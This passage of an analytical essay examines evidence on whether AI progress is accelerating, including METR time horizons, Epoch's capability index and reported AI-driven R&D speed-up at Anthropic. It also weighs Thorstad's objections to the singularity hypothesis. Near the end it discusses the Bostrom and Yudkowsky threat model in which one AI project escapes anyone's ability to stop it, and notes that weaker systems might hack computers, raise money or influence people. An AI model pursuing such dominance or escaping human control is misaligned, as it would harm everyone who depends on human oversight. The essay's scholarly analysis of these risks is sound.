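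Productivity growth since then hasn't shown a sustained acceleration. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of about 2.8% from 1947 to 1973, about 1.5% until the mid-1990s, nearly 3% over the next decade and about 1.5% from 2005 to 2019. Between 2019 and 2025 it grew by about 2% a year, faster than in the 2010s but slower than in either of the two fast periods. World output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and has recently grown by about 3% a year.

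Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that productivity statistics greatly understate growth because they miss improvements in product quality. He may be right that growth is higher than measured, but if the statistics missed the same two percentage points every year, correcting them would raise the growth rate without making it accelerate. The error would have to keep getting bigger for the statistics to miss double-exponential growth.

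The growth rate of AI companies' revenue has risen across three successive periods, as the test requires. According to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that Todd covers.

Todd attributes this to OpenAI having grown three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tenfold. When two quantities grow exponentially at different rates, the growth rate of their total always rises, even though each one's own rate is constant. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold and 8.2-fold. It can never grow more than tenfold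 a year, so the acceleration fades as the faster-growing company's share approaches 100%.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when the study appeared, this was about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and METR thought the trend might have sped up in 2024.

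METR (2026) published an updated version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January. Its doubling times get shorter as the starting year gets later:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

One change of pace is enough to produce this pattern, because all three periods include 2024 and 2025. If the horizon had doubled every 300 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time would be 179 days since 2019, 116 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table supports an acceleration around 2024, but it doesn't show a second one, and a double exponential requires a steadily rising growth rate.

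Later estimates don't add an independent period either. The writer Dror Poleg charts METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026 and gives doubling times of about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, also puts the doubling time at roughly four months. The 89-day estimate is shorter, but it starts in 2024, so the difference doesn't mean that progress slowed after January. The comparable figure, for 2023 onwards, barely changed.

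METR's tasks are also becoming too short to measure the strongest models reliably. The data-visualisation site Globaia shows a horizon of about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. The measure therefore reached its limit when more data would have been most useful.

Longer tasks wouldn't entirely solve the problem. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work, halving that rate doubles its horizon. A model that could complete every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely intelligent. As AI approaches human reliability, the horizon's growth could start to look hyperbolic partly because of how METR defines the horizon.

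### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI system is, so the index can compare systems tested on different benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

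According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Its later analysis found linear growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Other models have improved by 6 points a year.

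This is a single acceleration followed by a steady pace. The method favours that result because it allows only one breakpoint, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous. In a separate study, Epoch AI compared straight lines with hyperbolic and other curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of four measures showed an acceleration. A pair of straight lines did best on those three, though several curves that keep bending upwards also did well. Nagy and colleagues had much the same difficulty distinguishing the two patterns in a century of data on computers.

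It is hard to say how much improvement one point on the index represents. A rise from 130 to 150 doesn't mean that any ability grew by 15%, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A straight line on the index means exponential growth only if each extra point multiplies some underlying ability by the same factor. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If each new point represented a slightly smaller improvement than the last, a steady gain of 14 points a year would conceal a slowdown.

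Still, the choice of scale probably doesn't explain the change in 2024. Smoothly stretching a scale bends the whole curve and seldom creates a sudden break. METR, which measures tasks in minutes, found a similar change at about the same time. The two measures could share a bias, though, if developers began training their models on the kinds of problems that both use.

High scores don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

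### A possible second step at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported a further speed-up at the company. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

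The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

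With this estimate, there are three successive periods to compare:

| Period | Points per year | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | Best from any developer |
| April 2024 to October 2025 | about 15 | Best from any developer, and Anthropic's own |
| Since October 2025 | about 29 | Anthropic's own, including unreleased ones |

If each point represents an equal percentage improvement, this pattern matches a double exponential. The pace roughly doubled twice, about eighteen months apart, a much faster acceleration than in Kurzweil's formula for computing.

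The last row is not really comparable with the first, however. Globaia reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR added other developers' models. The lower figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, since part of its later progress would then be catching up. It could also be too low if other companies' older models had been trained more specifically for these benchmarks.

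Scores for released models also suggest a smaller increase in pace. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. That is only 1.3 times the earlier pace, and much of the gain came in a jump in November. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump in 2026 with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They do make it less likely, but there are only a few of them, all from one company.

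### Feedback or faster-growing spending

Kurzweil's theory requires both that progress speed up and that better technology cause the speedup, either by giving researchers better tools or by attracting more money.

AI tools probably had little to do with the step in 2024. Anthropic says that from 2023 to 2025 its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code and copied the results into their own files. Faster growth in computing investment is not an obvious cause either, since the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. A more likely cause is the new training method behind reasoning models, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. That fits Kurzweil's idea of a new paradigm better than his idea of feedback.

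The evidence for feedback is stronger in the later case. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number.

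The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. People are not good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the same kind of error could still inflate the staff's estimate.

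Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In every model he tried, this implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Anthropic's public statements have moved towards METR's view. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires that progress be twice as fast as before AI contributed much and that AI be a plausible cause of the speedup. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By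 early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

AI must help researchers far more than twofold to double the overall pace of AI progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and on software improvements that get more from the same computing. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and computing kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to triple to double the total. If software supplied two-thirds, its progress would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses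 a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the confidential version.

Software progress depends on computing for experiments as well as researchers' labor. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing for experiments stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much effective labor.

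She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. For the same reason, chip companies had to keep adding researchers just to hold their doubling time constant. If ideas get harder to find here too, the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. A one-time increase in the pace of progress could therefore still depend on continuing feedback, with better models making up for harder problems. That would be a case of Kurzweil's feedback loop, but it would produce ordinary exponential growth.

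*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether feedback from AI to AI research could sustain acceleration on its own. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR wrote it with seven other economists and summarised it in a July note for METR (2026). They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any such feedback, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The most uncertain factor is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Shortages of data, computing or experiments could end an acceleration, but the economists find the evidence for these limits too weak to rule out a long and rapid one.

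Feedback and spending are also hard to separate, because AI labor costs money. According to Globaia's account of Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Running them takes computing power, which sales of earlier models help pay for. This is close to Kurzweil's verbal explanation of the second exponential.

Another year of scores would help show whether progress at Anthropic sped up once or is still accelerating. Its models should gain about another 29 points by October 2027 if the pace stays at its current level, and about 46 if it keeps doubling every eighteen months. The result may still be ambiguous, since METR's confidence interval for the past year implies a pace anywhere from about 22 to 42 points a year.

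## Thorstad's growth-rate objection and the claim it targets

Even if progress at Anthropic has sped up twice, a record of a few years is weak evidence for a forecast of sustained acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Vanderbilt University philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues more generally that sustained accelerating growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs exceptionally strong evidence. He aims this growth-rate objection at the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. That hypothesis overlaps with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but it concerns machine intelligence, whereas the best data for the law concern the price of computing.

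### The growth Thorstad has in mind

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that artificial agents will learn to improve their own general intelligence, which will then grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history. He notes that most defenders imagine machines several powers of ten more intelligent than the average person. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, for example, set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Thorstad disputes only the growth that defenders expect. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level.

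"Accelerating" growth can mean that a quantity gains a larger absolute amount at each step or that its percentage growth rate rises. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. For example, a quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 gains more at each step but grows by 100% every time. Double-exponential and hyperbolic growth accelerate in both senses. Thorstad draws this distinction and says that growth rates usually mean percentages, yet he still counts exponential growth as one form the hypothesis can take.

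Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. He calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, the rise would take twenty years. Both figures are right, but they depend on the rates he chose. If intelligence doubled every year, it would rise a thousandfold in ten years, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, at a constant percentage growth rate. With a doubling time of four months, roughly that of METR's time horizons since 2023, the same rise would take forty months. A very large and fast increase therefore doesn't require the percentage growth rate to rise.

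Thorstad illustrates five growth curves (logarithmic, linear, exponential, hyperbolic and logistic), but not the double exponential that Kurzweil claims for computing. He mentions Kurzweil as someone who brought the singularity to public attention, quotes his 2005 forecast that technology will end illness, hunger and pollution, and cites him on uploading minds to computers. He never discusses the law of accelerating returns or its data, so someone else has to apply his reasons to Kurzweil's claims.

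### How heavy the burden of proof is

Thorstad explains in a footnote that by an extraordinary claim he means an implausible one, with a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence. His demand for extraordinary evidence then follows from probability theory. To reach even odds, a claim that starts at 1% needs evidence about a hundred times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while a claim that starts at 20% needs evidence only four times as likely.

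The burden of proof thus depends on the starting probability, which should differ from one curve to another. No measured quantity has ever become infinite, so a literal forecast that hyperbolic growth will continue to its end date should start with a probability close to zero. A thousandfold rise within two decades is rare, but computing power per dollar has risen that much more than once, doubling about every 1.7 years on average. Because computing power is an input to AI rather than a measure of intelligence, these precedents reduce the burden of proof but don't remove it.

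Thorstad applies the same burden of proof to exponential and hyperbolic growth, which is too coarse. His partial defence is that the growth has to be sustained over many powers of ten. He points out that world population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and that the United Nations now expects it to level off. But the objection also needs to specify how much growth counts as "sustained", since ten doublings are enough for the thousandfold rise that Loosemore and Goertzel ask for.

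Thorstad has somewhat softened his conclusion. In the working paper, also titled *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), he described the growth assumptions as "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" until defenders meet the burden. In the published version, he calls the assumptions "undersupported" and recommends low credence. The newer wording is easier to defend, since an argument about missing evidence can't show that a forecast is false.

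### What the defenders predict

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. He concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The word "explosion" suggests speed, but his argument describes only a mechanism and the level of intelligence it would eventually produce, with no equation or growth rate.

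In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument as a series of premises. He argues that there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any person, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. He makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

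Chalmers's crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He doesn't need this to hold forever, and suggests that a hundred generations of machines might be enough. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the starting level, which he uses as an example of superintelligence. Over thirty years, that is growth of about 17% a year, much slower than the recent improvement in AI chips. Chalmers thinks the steps would probably come faster, but his stated conclusion commits him only to a final level of intelligence and a loose deadline.

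Chalmers describes a hyperbolic scenario, which he credits to the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, machines take two years to double their own speed, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers says the laws of physics rule out this result, and he reserves the word "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it reaches infinity. Solomonoff's 1985 model did reach infinity, according to Sandberg's summary, between about 5 and 22 years after machines reach roughly human ability, depending on how much people spend on them.

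The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most specific growth claim, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His equation is

*dI/dt = O/R*,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is "optimization power", meaning the design effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The equation fits any curve until someone says how *O* and *R* behave. If both are constant, growth is linear. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.

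Bostrom obtained hyperbolic growth by letting recalcitrance fall as 1/*I* while the system added its own effort to that of its human designers. If *I* is 1 when the system contributes as much as everyone else, this gives

*dI/dt = c·I·(1 + I)*.

Bostrom supposed that intelligence had been doubling every 18 months before the system began to help, which fixes *c*. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, intelligence is a thousand times higher just before month 18, and it becomes infinite in month 18. Bostrom also classified possible takeoffs by duration: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. Thorstad reports that Bostrom finds a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely, but Bostrom's own phrase is that it "looks more likely". A moderate takeoff lasting several years could be a plain exponential.

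Kurzweil differs from all three because he starts with a historical trend. Chalmers cites a classification by Yudkowsky that places Kurzweil in an "accelerating change" school, separate from Good's "intelligence explosion" school. Chalmers does not rely on Kurzweil's kind of evidence. He thinks software is the main obstacle to AI and hardware trends are a poor guide to dates.

| | Growth curve | Speed | Final level |
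|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None given | An "explosion", without figures | Far above human |
| Chalmers | None required, only proportionate gains per generation | Within decades of human-level AI | As far above the best human as a human is above a mouse |
| Bostrom | Hyperbolic in his worked model | Minutes to years | High enough for one project to dominate the world |
| Kurzweil | Double-exponential for computing per dollar | Singularity in 2045 | A billion times all human intelligence |

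An objection to hyperbolic growth therefore applies fully only to Bostrom's worked model and to Solomonoff's. Chalmers and Good could accept the objection and keep their conclusions.

### Gains that shrink from one generation to the next

Thorstad mainly objects that Chalmers offers very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers writes that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in the systems designed, and he compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same. Both points are good, and even without them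 a single case would be weak evidence for a hundred generations of steady gains.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had criticized the thesis earlier, in a symposium of 26 responses to Chalmers. He argued that a series of ever-smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his own argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This definition keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether real machines could keep making gains of that size. Chalmers agrees that this question is the key issue, and says he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses concentrated on it.

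A limit can also be very high. Suppose that one generation is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor and that every later gain is a fixed share of the gain before it. The final level depends heavily on that share:

| Each gain, as a share of the previous gain | Final level, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 98% | 130 |
| 99% | 17,000 |

In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains are 10%, 5% and 2.5%. This is the 50% row of the table, where growth levels off almost immediately. But if each gain were 98% as large as the one before, intelligence would pass his hundredfold threshold before levelling off. Thorstad writes that the effect of even slightly diminishing returns becomes very large over many cycles of improvement. The table supports this, since the 95% and 99% rows differ enormously. It also shows that a defender can accept diminishing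 returns and argue only that they are mild.

Chalmers argues that even if intelligence hits a limit, faster and more numerous machines could still accomplish far more than people. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. This scenario would involve a large rise in speed that then stops, and Chalmers makes no claim about the shape of the growth.

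Chalmers also reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. If people could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher at training teachers, the same reasoning would predict a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' own limits soon restrict what better teaching can achieve. The parody shows that Good's argument needs evidence about the particular field, in this case AI research, though it doesn't refute the argument.

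### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. His argument applies Allen and Greaves's complexity brake to machines that improve themselves.

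The argument works against anyone who expects constant effort to produce constant percentage gains. It is less effective against Good's feedback loop, in which better machines also do more of the research. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If AI research followed the same pattern and AI did all of it, the doubling time would stay constant as long as each doubling of capability supplied 14% more effective research. Growth would accelerate with more than 14% and slow down with less, so the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself determine which happens.

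Thorstad also uses the chip data against Bostrom, who assumed roughly constant effort and so inferred from Moore's law that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad correctly replies that effort was not constant, and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware rose. But he measures the effort per doubling, which rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement. The effort per added transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold over the same period.

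In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/*I*^0.8, slightly more slowly than the 1/*I* he assumed. If effort is proportional to intelligence, his equation becomes *dI/dt = c·I*^1.8, and intelligence still reaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad's conclusion that Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth requires intelligence to grow much more slowly than hardware. For example, if each doubling of hardware added a fixed amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence would have risen 18-fold. Thorstad therefore needs a separate argument about how intelligence depends on computing.

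### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad bases his argument about bottlenecks on a fact about algorithms. If programmers can speed up the parts that take nine-tenths of the running time but not the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He expects self-improving AI to run into similar bottlenecks in hardware, since someone has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. He considers it implausible that all these processes will become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

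If one step in each round of improvement has a fixed minimum duration, growth can't be hyperbolic, because infinitely many rounds can't fit into a finite time unless every step keeps getting shorter. Double-exponential growth would also end once the doubling time could shrink no further, but fast exponential growth could still continue. Suppose that some ability doubles every two years and that bottlenecks stop research from ever going more than ten times faster. At that maximum speed, the ability would double every 2.4 months and rise a thousandfold in two years, as long as ideas didn't get harder to find.

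Thorstad again relies on Moore's law for evidence of physical constraints. Chips with more transistors in the same area need more power and are harder to cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Physical limits rule out infinite growth and will eventually stop any exponential. But ruling out a large rise that later levels off would require an estimate of the ceiling, which Thorstad doesn't provide. Modis's argument that all growth follows S-curves also lacks this estimate. Chalmers had already accepted that most feedback loops in nature run short of resources, but he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of machines.

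Some of Thorstad's comments on Bostrom's other examples are also stronger objections to sustained growth than to a short burst. Bostrom suggested that an AI system might improve quickly if it absorbed much more text, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad calls this plausible but sees no reason to expect superintelligence from it. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of text and improved a great deal without suddenly becoming superintelligent, so he was right about this example. He raises similar doubts about improved copies of human brains and about better hardware. A defender could still reply that several such gains in a row might multiply to a factor of a thousand.

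### Computing and intelligence

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

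This reason damages Kurzweil's argument most, because he treats a billionfold increase in computing as a billionfold increase in intelligence, and Thorstad's examples give good grounds to reject that step. The examples don't count against the claim about computing power per dollar, which isn't about intelligence.

Thorstad goes too far when he infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing. If intelligence grew with the square root of computing, it would grow more slowly than computing, as he says, but doubling computing every year would still double intelligence every two years. His inference holds if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing, so that each doubling of computing adds the same amount of intelligence. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require double-exponential growth in computing, which Kurzweil claims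 to have found.

Even that would not help Kurzweil much. His 2001 formula gives 10^9.4 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000 and 10^24.4 in 2045. On a logarithmic scale that starts at one calculation per second, intelligence would rise by a factor of only 2.6 over those 45 years. The starting point is arbitrary, but no reasonable choice would give a billionfold increase.

### Felten's objection to infinite growth

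Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote a shorter critique of growth rates, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, for the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He writes that exponential growth is common and that only its rate is unusual in computing. By his figures, computing capacity has doubled every 18 months for about fifty years, or 33 times, for a ten-billionfold increase.

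Felten rejects the hyperbolic curve, in which machine intelligence would improve at an infinite rate on some date. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect this, and he is surely right that it won't literally happen. But Kurzweil has said since 2001 that growth rates stay finite, so this part of the critique doesn't apply to his claim. Felten acknowledges that "singularity" may have another meaning, which he leaves for his next post.

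Thorstad also claims more broadly that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially. This would count against Kurzweil's double exponential, but it is too strong. Nagy and colleagues found shrinking doubling times in all six of their long series on information technology. In a comment under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agrees that growth rates can't rise forever, but thinks most people would call it a singularity if they rose much further, and he asks whether the economy still has room to grow by 10% or 100% a year.

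Long-run economic history partly supports both of them. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, found that two million years of estimated world output fit a combination of three exponentials better than a hyperbola. The three correspond to hunting, farming and industry, with fitted doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Growth within each era was close to exponential, as Felten would expect, but it became more than a hundred times faster from one era to the next. Such an acceleration has happened only twice, and estimates of output in the distant past are very rough, but the prior probability of another one still shouldn't be close to zero.

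In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten makes nearly the same point as Thorstad about inputs and outputs. The ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially. He concludes that exponential inputs produced only linear improvement.

That conclusion depends on how chess ratings work. A player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, which gives odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Both measures are valid, so the same games can show either linear or exponential progress.

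Chalmers wrote in 2010 that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, and he asked for a measure that fits people's intuitive judgements. No such measure has won general acceptance. Thorstad is right to ask defenders what they mean by a thousandfold increase in intelligence. But his own claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware also needs a unit, so he can't treat it as settled either. A better test would measure how much AI research a more capable system can do, since that research drives the feedback.

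### Estimating the returns to research

Someone who accepts Thorstad's standard of proof can still try to meet it by measuring how much extra research each improvement in AI makes possible, compared with how much harder the next improvement becomes.

Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed to run an AI researcher, so the same machines can run twice as many. Research also needs computing for experiments. On Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, doubling the labor without adding computing for experiments makes research only about 41% faster. If software were like chips, research would need to speed up by only 14% to keep the doubling time constant, so a 41% speedup would make progress accelerate. If each doubling in software instead required over 41% more research than the last, progress would slow down. The outcome therefore depends on how much more research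 each doubling requires, which researchers can try to estimate but which is still very uncertain.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, turns such uncertainties into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* It simulated what might happen once AI can do AI research without people. The model's three main inputs are the initial speed-up in progress, which Forethought puts at between 2 and 32 times; the chance that progress then accelerates, which it puts at 60%; and the room for improvement before software reaches its limits, which it puts at 6 to 16 powers of ten. Forethought holds the amount of computing constant, an assumption it considers conservative.

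| Progress, in years at the usual pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

This forecast describes a burst that ends when software reaches its limits, so most of Thorstad's objections to endless growth don't apply to it. Six powers of ten would allow about twenty doublings. The percentages come from the authors' judgements about the three inputs, and readers can enter their own on a website. Thorstad could reasonably ask why anyone should give acceleration a 60% chance when most research gets harder with time. The model makes the disagreement precise, but it isn't the extraordinary evidence he wants.

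In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also points to a neglected class of curves that grow faster than an exponential without ever becoming infinite. Kurzweil's double exponential belongs to this class, which Thorstad's five curves leave out.

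Ord also emphasises the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If each round of improvement takes a month, only twelve rounds fit into a year, and the result is finite however large each gain is. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every month goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is double-exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth requires the rounds to become shorter without limit, but training runs, experiments and factory construction all take time.

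### What a weaker growth claim can support

Defenders can avoid much of Thorstad's objection if they give up hyperbolic growth and predict a fast exponential or a burst that ends. His best reply is that these weaker claims may not support the conclusions people have drawn from the original one. He applies this reply mainly to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. In that argument, one AI project pulls so far ahead of the others that nobody can stop it.

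That step depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In Bostrom's hyperbolic model, when the leading project reaches 1,000 times its starting level, a project one month behind has reached only about 25 times, so the leader is forty times as capable. If both projects instead double once a year, a one-month delay leaves the rival about 6% behind, however long the growth continues. Anyone who assumes exponential rather than hyperbolic growth therefore needs another reason to expect one project to dominate. Thorstad adds that slower growth gives governments and the public more time to learn and react.

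He describes two further difficulties. Less powerful systems might be able to hack computers, raise money or influence people, but showing that such abilities could end humanity takes more argument than showing it for a system with nearly unlimited power. If the danger lies further in the future, research on today's systems may prove irrelevant, while later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

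Thorstad also argues that slower growth would weaken the case for some plans based on optimistic forecasts. A person who expects a singularity soon might pay to have their brain preserved for later uploading, but a longer wait makes it more likely that the method will fail or the preservation company will go out of business. Proposals to make AI companies share extreme profits would also be less urgent if those profits came later or were smaller.

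These answers are strongest against claims about one dominant project and weaker against the claims of Good and Chalmers, who argue only that machines will end up far more intelligent than people. Growth that is slower in Thorstad's sense can also still be fast by ordinary standards. If a machine started at the human level and doubled in intelligence every year, its percentage growth rate would stay constant, but it would reach about a thousand times the human level in ten years. That would leave little room for postponing the problem to later generations, a possibility Thorstad raises for distant threats.
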